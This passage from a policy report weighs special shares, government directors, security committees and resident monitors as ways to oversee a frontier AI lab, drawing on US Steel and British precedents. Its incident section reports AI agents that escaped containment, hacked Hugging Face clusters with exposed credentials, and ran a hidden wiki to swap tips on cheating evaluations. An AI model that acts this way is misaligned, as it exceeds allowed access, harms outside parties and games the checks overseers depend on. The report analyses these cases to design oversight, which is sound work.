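The terms are unusually personal, because while Trump is president, consent has to come from him or someone he chooses. Once he leaves office, it has to come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. In a letter to the company that November, Trump (2025) described himself as the holder of the share and handed the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. He also used the share's other main right, to appoint one director, and chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. The companies had announced that the seat would go to an independent director. Shapiro is independent of US Steel's managers but not of the government, and he keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

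US Steel's charter bars anyone tied to Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace the company's management, from exercising the vetoes on Trump's behalf. A similar clause would be worth including in a lab's charter to exclude people with interests in rival labs.

### Granite City

The first test came within three months. On September 5, 2025, US Steel announced that it would stop sending steel slabs to Granite City at the end of October, which would effectively shut the plant, according to United Steelworkers' *Not So Fast* (2025). The company planned to process the slabs in Pennsylvania and Indiana and keep paying the plant's workers, who numbered about 800.

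Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called US Steel's chief executive and said he wouldn't allow it and that Trump would use the share. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relays this account from the *Wall Street Journal*. On September 19 the company reversed its decision and promised to supply the plant indefinitely.

Officials may never have issued a formal veto. The White House said it intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025). US Steel wouldn't discuss the matter, and the union took credit for the outcome. If the call changed the company's mind, the government can use the share to stop a decision without formally invoking it. But a threat made over the phone leaves no written decision for a court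 to review.

The plant still seems to be useful to the company. In December the company began restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces, and the plant was making steel again by March. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026) attributes the restart to customer demand and reports roughly 400 new employees. Outsiders can't tell how much the share contributed to the restart.

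### Security or jobs?

The Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* defends the share as a way to make a company loyal to the government as a stockholder when their priorities differ. It also values the share's flexibility, since a typical CFIUS agreement sets fixed limits, while the holder of a veto can hear the company's reasons and allow a particular plan. The government can get such a share only if the company consents, on terms much like those other companies have accepted.

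Flexibility is the most useful of these points for AI. A fixed ban on using models above some level of ability would soon look too strict or too lax, whereas a consent requirement lets officials approve a plan when test results are good. The loyalty argument is weaker, because a veto can stop managers from acting against the government's wishes but doesn't oblige them to pursue its aims. Consent to the special share was also less voluntary than it sounds, since one president had already blocked the deal.

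The Harvard piece concedes that special shares may only rarely be the right solution. If a deal is very dangerous, keeping officials involved may not make it safe, and if the danger is small, their involvement may scare off the buyer. The worst risks from frontier AI seem to fall into the first category, which is a reason to put some limits in law, where a lab can't negotiate them away.

Critics see the Granite City intervention as political. R Street, a free-market think tank, describes the plant as unprofitable and compares the episode with the French government's intervention at the carmaker Renault in 2015. France spent about $1.3 billion on Renault shares, temporarily raising its stake from 15% to almost 20%, to defeat a shareholder resolution that would have denied it double voting rights. France had to buy ordinary shares, but Lutnick got what he wanted with a phone call, so a special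 share makes this kind of intervention much cheaper.

The facts at Granite City mostly support the critics. The plant hadn't made its own steel since 2023, and the slabs would have gone to other American plants, so the country would have lost little steelmaking. On Columbia Law School's podcast *Uncle Sam, Shareholder*, former Treasury official Jim Millstein says nobody would expect the government to use its US Steel right outside a major conflict. Defenders can reply that a closed plant is hard to reopen in a war, and that Granite City's furnace is now running. That is a reasonable security argument, but Lutnick's public complaint was about paying workers at an idle plant, which he called "nonsense".

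### British shares in British companies

US Steel had a foreign buyer. The closest precedent for a company without one is in Britain, where the government kept special shares in many of the state-owned companies it sold to private investors, including telephone, gas, water and electricity companies. Most of these shares were temporary, whereas the US Steel share has no end date. By 2000 the shares in British Steel, Jaguar and the regional electricity companies had all expired or been redeemed, according to Hansard (2000), but the government kept those in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, which make military equipment.

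The special share in BAE mainly protects rules about foreign shareholders and the citizenship of directors. The one in Rolls-Royce is a better model for a lab because it also protects a particular technology. Under Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association*, the company needs the minister's written consent before it sells a material part of the business that makes nuclear propulsion for submarines. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of the business's net assets or average profits, or if the sale price is at least 25% of those net assets. Connected sales count together, so the company can't avoid the rule by selling the business in small parts. If the minister asks for a ruling on the value of the assets or profits, the auditors' figure is final.

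These shares caused existing investors no loss, because the government created each one while it still owned the company. Buyers therefore knew about the special share before they invested. Lab A's investors bought their shares without any such condition.

European law limits how vague a special share's powers can be. In 2003 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Britain's special share in the airport company BAA, which had let the government block the sale of certain airports and had capped any one shareholder's votes at 15%. The court found that this unlawfully restricted the free movement of capital, and rejected Britain's argument that it was ordinary company law. A year earlier the court had struck down a French special share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine but upheld Belgian ones in two gas companies, although both governments wanted to protect energy supplies. Under the French rules,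 investors could not tell when the minister would refuse approval. The Belgian minister could oppose only a few decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, had to do so within 21 days, and had to give reasons that a court could review.

The rulings don't bind the United States, and EU law gives governments more freedom in defence. But the Belgian shares are a good template for a lab, where a secret or open-ended veto would be easy to abuse. The usual British approach was much looser. In Hansard (1995), a minister said the government couldn't define in advance when it would use its special shares.

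### A veto list for a lab

A special share in Lab A might cover four decisions.

| Decision that needs consent | A workable trigger | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring model weights | Any copy that leaves approved data centres, and any sale, licence or publication of the weights | Train a smaller model on the large one's answers and transfer that |
| Repealing the safety framework | Any change that drops a test, loosens a limit or adds an exception | Keep the text and interpret it loosely |
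| Internal deployment | Any use, outside testing, of a model that scores above a set level on named tests | Run the tests in a way that keeps the score low |
| Selling control | Any deal, or series of connected deals, that transfers 25% of the votes or of the research business | License the technology to the buyer, who then hires the staff |

The veto would work best on a sale of control. Such sales are rare and need lawyers and signatures, and a buyer won't pay if the charter makes the sale void. The veto would also suit a repeal of the framework, because that is a formal act with a date and a text.

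Voiding a transfer of weights is less useful, because a court can cancel a licence but can't retrieve every copy. The lab would have to ask the government before transferring weights, and the government would need technical controls on copying to back up its veto.

A special share is least suited to controlling internal deployment. A lab may start using new versions of a model every few weeks, and the lab carries out the measurement that determines whether a version needs consent. Rolls-Royce's articles suggest a partial solution. Under them, auditors settle asset values, and CAISI or an independent evaluator could settle capability scores in the same way.

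Tests go out of date quickly, and rewriting a charter every time would be slow. The British articles let the board adopt regulations, with the minister's approval, that change how the protected clauses apply without changing the articles themselves. Lab A and the government could keep the list of tests in similar regulations.

### What a veto can't do

A veto, like a designated director's right of consent, can't make a company do anything. The share in US Steel lets the government stop Nippon from reducing its $11 billion investment, but Nippon's promise to invest is in a separate national security agreement. The share also doesn't prevent the company from moving work to non-union plants within the United States, one of the union's main fears about the sale, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article.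 The union had to bargain for more, and in November 2026 it won a commitment to spend $4.5 billion on plants where it represents the workers, including on safety improvements, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026).

At Lab A, the holder of a special share could stop managers from deleting a promise to test every model for help with biological weapons. The holder couldn't make them hire good people to run the tests or give those people enough computing power, and could protect the promise only if Lab A had already made it.

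The holder has some indirect leverage, because managers who want its consent may offer safety work in return. Labour experts told Bloomberg Law that the US Steel share could help the union in bargaining in much the same way. But the leverage lasts only as long as the lab wants to do something that requires consent. A lab content with its present models could neglect its safety research for years without needing any.

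The holder of the share also has to know that a decision is coming. The government could easily find out about Granite City because US Steel told 800 workers and their union its plans. But nobody has to announce when a model starts doing an AI lab's research.

### When the government also makes money

An ordinary shareholding gives the government informal influence. Millstein, who helped restructure companies for the Treasury after the 2008 financial crisis, expects directors to check with a government owner, even one without special rights, before doing anything important. A small stake like the one OpenAI reportedly offered could therefore bring real influence, but no charter would define it, and the government could lose money by using that influence for safety.

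If the government owned 10% of Lab A, its holding would be worth $40 billion. If it then delayed a release and Lab A's value fell by 5%, the government would lose $2 billion on paper. If it held only a special share, it would lose nothing on the share. But the government already has a financial interest in every successful company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A $2 billion loss also wouldn't matter much to the federal budget.

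The political damage from a falling share price may matter more. In *The Shareholder President*, Strada imagines a chemical company, ChemCo, whose largest shareholder is the government. The president has boasted about the investment and is running for re-election. A whistleblower then tells the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, that ChemCo has hidden evidence that its best-selling cleaner causes cancer. Fearing the embarrassment of a fall in the share price, the president orders the agency's chairman to drop the investigation or be fired. In an AI version, the whistleblower could be a member of a lab's safety team and the agency could be CAISI.

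According to Strada, the government ends up as regulator, investor and political actor at once. As an investor, it wants the share price to rise, as does the politician who made the deal, but as a regulator it may have to do something that lowers the price.

Congress limited these conflicts when the government bought shares in banks and carmakers after 2008. It created a special inspector general and an oversight panel that reported every 30 days, and officials promised to sell the shares as soon as they could. The government has no date for selling its 9.9% stake in Intel, and Congress set up no comparable safeguards. Strada adds that regulators who once had some independence from the president can no longer be expected to resist him.

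A special share removes the government's financial motive for intervening in a company but leaves its political motives. The government had no money at stake in US Steel, and it still intervened to keep a plant open. For safety purposes, a purely non-economic share would therefore be better than a tenth of Lab A's stock, but it would need limits on the reasons for which officials could refuse consent.

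### Lab A's special share

Congress has given the Commerce Secretary a special share in Lab A with the four vetoes in the table. The charter requires the Secretary's consent before Lab A uses any model that scores above 80 on an agreed set of tests. The managers score their new model at 78, but an important part of that score comes from an earlier version. They conclude that they don't need consent, and the Secretary never hears about it.

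The outcome changes if an outside evaluator has to certify the score. The evaluator tests the current version and gets 86, so the managers must apply. The Secretary has 21 days to decide, as the Belgian minister did, and asks CAISI for advice. She can't order Lab A to repeat its other tests or listen to its safety team, but she can refuse the application until it has done both. Managers who are eager to start will probably agree within a week.

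The charter also has to specify what happens if the government doesn't respond to a proposal. Rolls-Royce may make one kind of change to its articles if the minister hasn't objected within 20 business days. At Lab A, that rule would reward managers for submitting a complicated plan when CAISI was busy. It would be safer to treat silence as a refusal and give the lab a quick appeal to a court.

If the managers started without the Secretary's consent, voiding their decision would achieve little because the model would already have done the work. As with a security committee, the law would need to set penalties. The president can also dismiss the Secretary, so a call from the White House could get her to consent as quickly as Lutnick's call saved Granite City.

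The share would be a much more dependable way to stop a rival from buying Lab A a year later. No one would have to discover the plan, because the buyer's lawyers would read the charter and refuse to complete the purchase without the Secretary's signature.

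## Would these tools make a catastrophe less likely?

Lab A's special share would work well to stop a rival from buying the company, but AI is more likely to cause mass harm in other ways. Thieves could steal the weights of a dangerous model. A lab could release a model that helps users build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. A model could act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use, which researchers call loss of control. Competition could also lead several labs to skip precautions they would otherwise take.

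These routes leave very different amounts of time to react, and no single tool covers them all.

| Route | Time to react | Security committee | Designated director | Resident monitor | Special share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Perhaps hours | Can set strict access rules in advance | Can argue for a bigger security budget | Can check that staff follow the rules | Blocks a sale or licence, but not a thief |
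| Dangerous release | Weeks | Can withhold consent | Can object, and report to officials | Can tell officials if the tests were weak | Blocks it only if the charter lists releases |
| Loss of control inside the lab | Minutes to weeks | Can require monitoring and an automatic stop before work begins | Usually hears afterwards | Can notice early signs and gaps in monitoring | Can delay internal use, but not an escape during training |
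| A race between labs | Months | Can hold one lab to its own standards | Can resist pressure in one boardroom | Can check whether each lab keeps its promises | Can stop a lab from weakening its safety framework |

### Theft and public release

A tool helps against theft only if it improves security before anyone tries to steal something. That favours the security committee and its control plans, with a monitor to check that people follow them.

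A lab's own assurances are not enough. OpenAI's (2025) voluntary commitments included strict access controls, tests by hired hackers and rewards for people who report flaws. Those commitments didn't stop OpenAI's own agents from breaking into its research systems in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence service might have found similar openings.

But labs want to keep their weights, so the government has less need to control their decisions here. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asked governments to require developers to secure their systems. A legal security standard with regular inspections would probably achieve most of what a committee could.

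A public release is slower and easier to stop. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration already prevents releases regularly, on criteria it hasn't specified. Companies also hold models back themselves. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). A monitor could tell officials whether the test results matched what managers were telling them, but the government wouldn't need a seat or a share in the company to stop a release.

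### What an insider would have known in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of loss of control, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent used the same store to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

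When the agents crashed the store on July 4, the security staff who responded rebuilt it and closed some of the security holes. They also wiped the agents' message board, without knowing how important it was. OpenAI then restarted its cyber evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and internet access again. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. By July 12 the agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, and OpenAI's security alarm didn't go off until a week later.

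An insider could therefore have seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack. The table compares this with two other incidents that year.

| Incident | When people inside could know | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Late May | July 16 to 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Agents' use of a German wiki | Weeks before it became public, according to employees | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
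| September escape | September 20, within about 18 minutes | September 25 | OpenAI |

A resident monitor might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security leaders had at least as much access as a monitor would, and they didn't connect the July crash with what colleagues had seen in May. A monitor would also have had to pick the right signal out of a great many. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Most had caused no known harm outside the labs, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

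A monitor could more easily have asked which experiments were running without the software that checks models' written reasoning. The evaluations behind the attack were among them. OpenAI later found that its current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A monitor doesn't need a deep understanding of the model to find a gap like this, and finding it is probably the most useful thing a monitor could have done that June.

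The wiki incident is better evidence for a legal right of access. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents spent roughly two months using a largely dormant German website to swap tips on cheating in their evaluations. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and kept it out of an investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research. If so, two respected outside groups missed important information because the company decided what they would look at.

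The September escape was much less serious, but it shows how little time there may be to respond. A research agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it reached staff three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

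No committee or cabinet secretary can act that fast. They can require an automatic stop beforehand, and a monitor can test it in a drill. That check would be useful because OpenAI's kill switch failed during the September escape, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has stopped work several times without an official present. After the Hugging Face attack, it halted some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to its research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Earlier in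 the summer, it had suspended an internal deployment to add safeguards, which Mowshowitz praised.

These decisions are evidence that a lab will sometimes give up time and money for safety. But the two-week pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The September pause is more encouraging because the escape did little harm, although OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then. Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack on September 9, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

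OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. A monitor could have told the government whether the promised safeguards were in place, and a committee with a right of consent could have kept the work on hold if they weren't.

### Competition between labs

One lab's recklessness can lower another's standards. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September 2026 about a joint pause with rival labs, but that agreement might be hard to reach.

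A designated director or security committee at a single lab can do little to make a catastrophe less likely, because slowing that lab gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Monitors at every American lab could help more, because a company would have less reason to fear a joint pause if it trusted them to notice when a competitor broke the agreement. But those monitors would not see what Chinese labs were doing, and officials who fear losing to China might not want a pause at all.

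### The case for inside control, premise by premise

The safety argument for these tools depends on four claims: that the greatest dangers may arise before release, that outsiders can't see those dangers, that companies under competition won't always stop on their own, and that the government would make them stop.

The idea that models can be dangerous before release has good support. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect that if models develop dangerous properties, they will probably do so during training. The Hugging Face attack fits this, but OpenAI was running the model with reduced safeguards to find out what it could do. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software controls cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Mills reported that some people at OpenAI regard the attack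 as a one-off for this reason. The case for danger before release is also weaker for biological weapons, since most people who might want one can't use a model until a lab releases it or someone steals it.

The claim that outsiders can't see the danger is only partly true. Outside researchers uncovered the wiki, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI admitted its own part. But 北京商报 reported that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems, after reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Two affected companies hadn't noticed until Anthropic warned them, the newspaper said. Outsiders tend to find incidents that leave traces on somebody else's computers. They would be much less likely to find a model quietly sabotaging safety research inside its own lab.

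Asking the company doesn't always work either. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Commission received a report about it, but the EU code that OpenAI signed sets no deadline for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A better reporting law could fix part of this problem without putting anyone inside a lab, although the lab would still decide what counted as an incident.

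Companies evidently do stop sometimes, so the third premise is true only in its modest form. In late June, as the section on security committees described, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and let it continue. OpenAI later paused its most capable models over a smaller escape. Some labs may not learn to pause in such cases, and OpenAI may not do so again when a rival is two months ahead.

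The last premise is the weakest. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump, after meeting China's president in September, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. OpenAI had just paused its own training, and a government director who followed the president's lead might have argued against the pause.

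Supporters can point out that the administration does block some releases. A government may be more willing to delay a product that hackers could use than to slow the research that keeps it ahead of China, but a future president might disagree. The monitors' reports could also reach Congress, which may want more caution than the White House does.

Officials may also lack the skill to judge what they see. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the government is short of technical expertise, and they think a model's dangers are hardest to assess during training, which is when inside oversight is supposed to help most. When the administration briefed companies in August on its plan for reviewing models before release, it had not defined how much national risk would matter, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Hiring can solve some of this. In the meantime,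 officials can do useful work that needs less expertise, such as checking whether the monitoring software is switched on.

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that 60 of every 100 potential catastrophes begin inside a lab, that outsiders would miss 30 of those, and that the lab would carry on anyway in 15 of the 30. Inside control would prevent seven or eight catastrophes if the government stopped half of those 15, but only one or two if it stopped one in ten.

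In the other 15 cases, the lab would have stopped by itself. If officials in a hurry overruled the managers in five of them, most of the benefit would disappear, even under the more optimistic assumption. The real numbers could be very different, but the tools would do more good if officials could slow a lab down but not speed it up. Monitors fit that description well. A director with an ordinary vote doesn't, and a special share might not either, because a president could trade the government's consent for faster work.

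### Licensing, audits and published frameworks

The government could also regulate labs from outside, and the main options differ in how much they require of a lab. California's SB 53 makes companies publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the aim as gathering evidence while trusting companies to design their own precautions. This approach is cheap and flexible, but a company with a weak framework can still comply with the law.

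Mandatory audits add an independent check. In September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate to require audits of models against government-set standards before internal as well as external use. Audits might have found that monitoring was missing at OpenAI. But an annual audit in April would have come before the agents left their first note, and one in August after the attack.

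Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the lab, which can't start or continue until it has shown that its precautions are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moves some way towards this idea. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also admits that arguments about AI safety can't yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. A regulator might therefore have to choose between refusing nearly everyone and accepting weak evidence.

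A computing threshold like the one in Wills's plan can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below California's proposed threshold. They prefer rules that apply to large developers as companies. Board seats and resident monitors already work at the company level, but Congress could write a licensing law that does too.

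ARI's plan shows how much outside regulation could achieve without a government director or a special share. It would set binding safety standards and give each large developer a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors. It would also cover internal deployment, and labs would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and report major changes within four business days. In an emergency, a senior official could halt development or use for 72 hours, or longer if the government went to court. The examiners would be close to a resident monitor, and they may be the most valuable part of the plan, since supervision does seem to restrain banks.

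### What a hold on corporate decisions adds

A regulator usually needs a rule that covers the problem, or strong evidence of danger, before it can act. Under ARI's plan, a court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold an emergency order. In the first week of July, OpenAI had a crashed server and some exposed credentials. It also had a month-old observation that agents were leaving notes for one another, but its security leaders didn't know about it. A judge might well have found this evidence insufficient.

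A security committee with a right of consent could have refused to let the evaluations restart until someone explained the crash, without having to prove that serious harm was imminent. The agents regained internet access by July 8 and found the Hugging Face credentials two days later, so even a week's delay might have given the team that saw the warning signs in May time to come forward.

Control also extends to decisions that regulators rarely touch, such as how much computing power the safety team gets or whether an executive's bonus depends on a launch date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees the result. A regulator might see only the final decision, but a committee member could ask why management had rejected a recommendation and press for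 a different decision before the company had announced a date and promised the model to customers.

A licence could do part of this by requiring a lab to stop work after an escape until the regulator agrees to a restart. That rule would apply to every lab, and a court could review how officials used it. Control over corporate decisions is most useful when a danger appears that no existing rule covers. Officials then have to use their own judgement, and the tool doesn't require them to be cautious.

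## Can the government impose them when no foreign owner is involved?

No current law clearly lets the president order Lab A to accept a public director, a security committee or a special share. But he can make oversight a condition of something a lab wants, such as foreign investment, classified contracts or permission to serve foreign customers. In June 2026 officials used this kind of leverage to keep two companies' best models away from most users.

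*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a 2024 Institute for Law & AI memorandum by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, examines whether the government could track and license frontier models without new legislation. It concludes that the government could not do all of this, but it identifies several laws that could allow part of it. The table shows what has to happen before officials can use the main ones.

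| Source of authority | What triggers it | What it could do at a lab with no foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Section 721 of the Defense Production Act (CFIUS) | A foreign person gaining control or certain smaller stakes | Nothing until a foreign investor arrives |
| FOCI rules | A clearance and a foreign interest | Nothing, though a clearance brings its own security rules |
| Other Defense Production Act powers | A national defence purpose | Demand information and put government orders first |
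| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad, and a foreign interest in the transaction | Restrict sales to foreigners |
| Export controls | An export, which can include showing technology to a foreigner in the United States | Require a licence for foreign customers and staff |
| Procurement conditions | A company that wants federal business | Add terms to a contract the lab is free to refuse |

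### A foreign investor or a classified contract

Lab A could give CFIUS jurisdiction simply by raising money from a foreign investor. The committee can review a foreign investor's minority stake in a company that works with critical technologies or holds certain sensitive personal data, if the investor also gains a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a role in important decisions. Foreign investment is common at real labs. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic in 2025. The committee generally cannot review an investment that gives the foreign investor neither control nor any of those rights.

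CFIUS can impose conditions on the American company as well as the investor, but only to reduce a risk that arises from the deal. It could send a monitor to check that a foreign fund can't read Lab A's model weights. It would struggle to justify a rule about Lab A's own use of a dangerous model, because the danger would be the same if the fund sold its shares. But a company that badly wants a deal may accept more than the law requires. US Steel, for example, agreed to vetoes over plant closures that were only loosely connected to Japanese ownership.

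If Lab A wanted to do classified work, officials would gain only limited control over it. Lab A would have to get its senior managers cleared, appoint a security officer and let DCSA inspect its classified work, but as a wholly American company it wouldn't need outside directors. If a foreign investor had the right to a board seat, Lab A would need at least one outside director and a security committee as well.

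Such a committee also oversees export-controlled information. If the Commerce Department put a frontier model under export control, the committee would have to check how the lab guarded it, even if the model had nothing to do with the Pentagon. The committee still wouldn't decide whether the model was safe to run.

### The rest of the Defense Production Act

Most of the Defense Production Act of 1950 has nothing to do with foreign ownership. Title VII lets officials demand reports, take testimony and inspect a company's books, records and property. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025, but the power is still in the act.

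This power is the closest existing law comes to authorizing a resident monitor, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends. Bullock and colleagues found the main objections to Biden's order unconvincing, though they noted that officials had traditionally used the power for one-off industry surveys, not indefinite reporting. Ball and Frazier (2026) reply in *Kicking the Tires* that Congress meant it to help administer the rest of the act, for example by finding weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a lab to hand over a model doesn't fit that purpose. A demand for Lab A's test results looks much easier to defend than a permanent monitor in its offices, and the inspector could not stop the lab from doing anything in either case.

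Title I is more forceful. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Bullock and colleagues imagine officials reserving scarce chips for labs that meet safety conditions, or ordering other labs to put different work first. They say the law has never been used this aggressively.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of its models. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that the government's case is strongest when it wants an existing product sooner, and gets weaker as it demands something the company doesn't sell. He also noted that the allocation power is largely untested. Presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, although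 the Trump and Biden administrations both used it to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts are wary of finding vast powers in vague statutes, and the Supreme Court had recently used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. Even a generous reading of Title I would probably not give the government a board seat, because a board seat isn't a material, a service or a facility.

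Two other parts of the act depend on companies' cooperation. Title III lets the government subsidize or buy from companies, and the Pentagon used it in 2025 to buy shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Labs that wanted a joint pause could use such an agreement.

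Most of these powers are also temporary. They were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but Trump was still using the act in late October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The DPA Modernization Act would extend the existing act by five years, but it would confine Title I to declared emergencies and limit share purchases. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April. Section 708 and the CFIUS provisions don't expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

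### Emergency powers and federal contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or forbid transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a president could use the act to make labs pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas. But a flaw in Lab A's own model hardly comes from abroad, and the act exempts "informational materials", which might include what a model writes. The tariff ruling has since made it riskier to read the act broadly.

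The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president seize or shut down certain electronic devices in an emergency, possibly including computers. Bullock and colleagues thought a president was unlikely to use it against labs, and Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject such an attempt.

The government can set conditions on its purchases even when there is no foreign owner or emergency. An agency could refuse to buy from a lab that had no security committee or turned away government evaluators. But the conditions must be reasonably related to efficient purchasing. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that President Biden had probably exceeded his procurement powers by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A requirement to secure the model an agency is buying would be legally safer than one covering all of a lab's research.

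The government can also withhold business from a company. In early 2026 it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

### How officials held back Anthropic's models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which companies would show the government powerful models before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

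Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

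On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the new order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

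The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation aimed at exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

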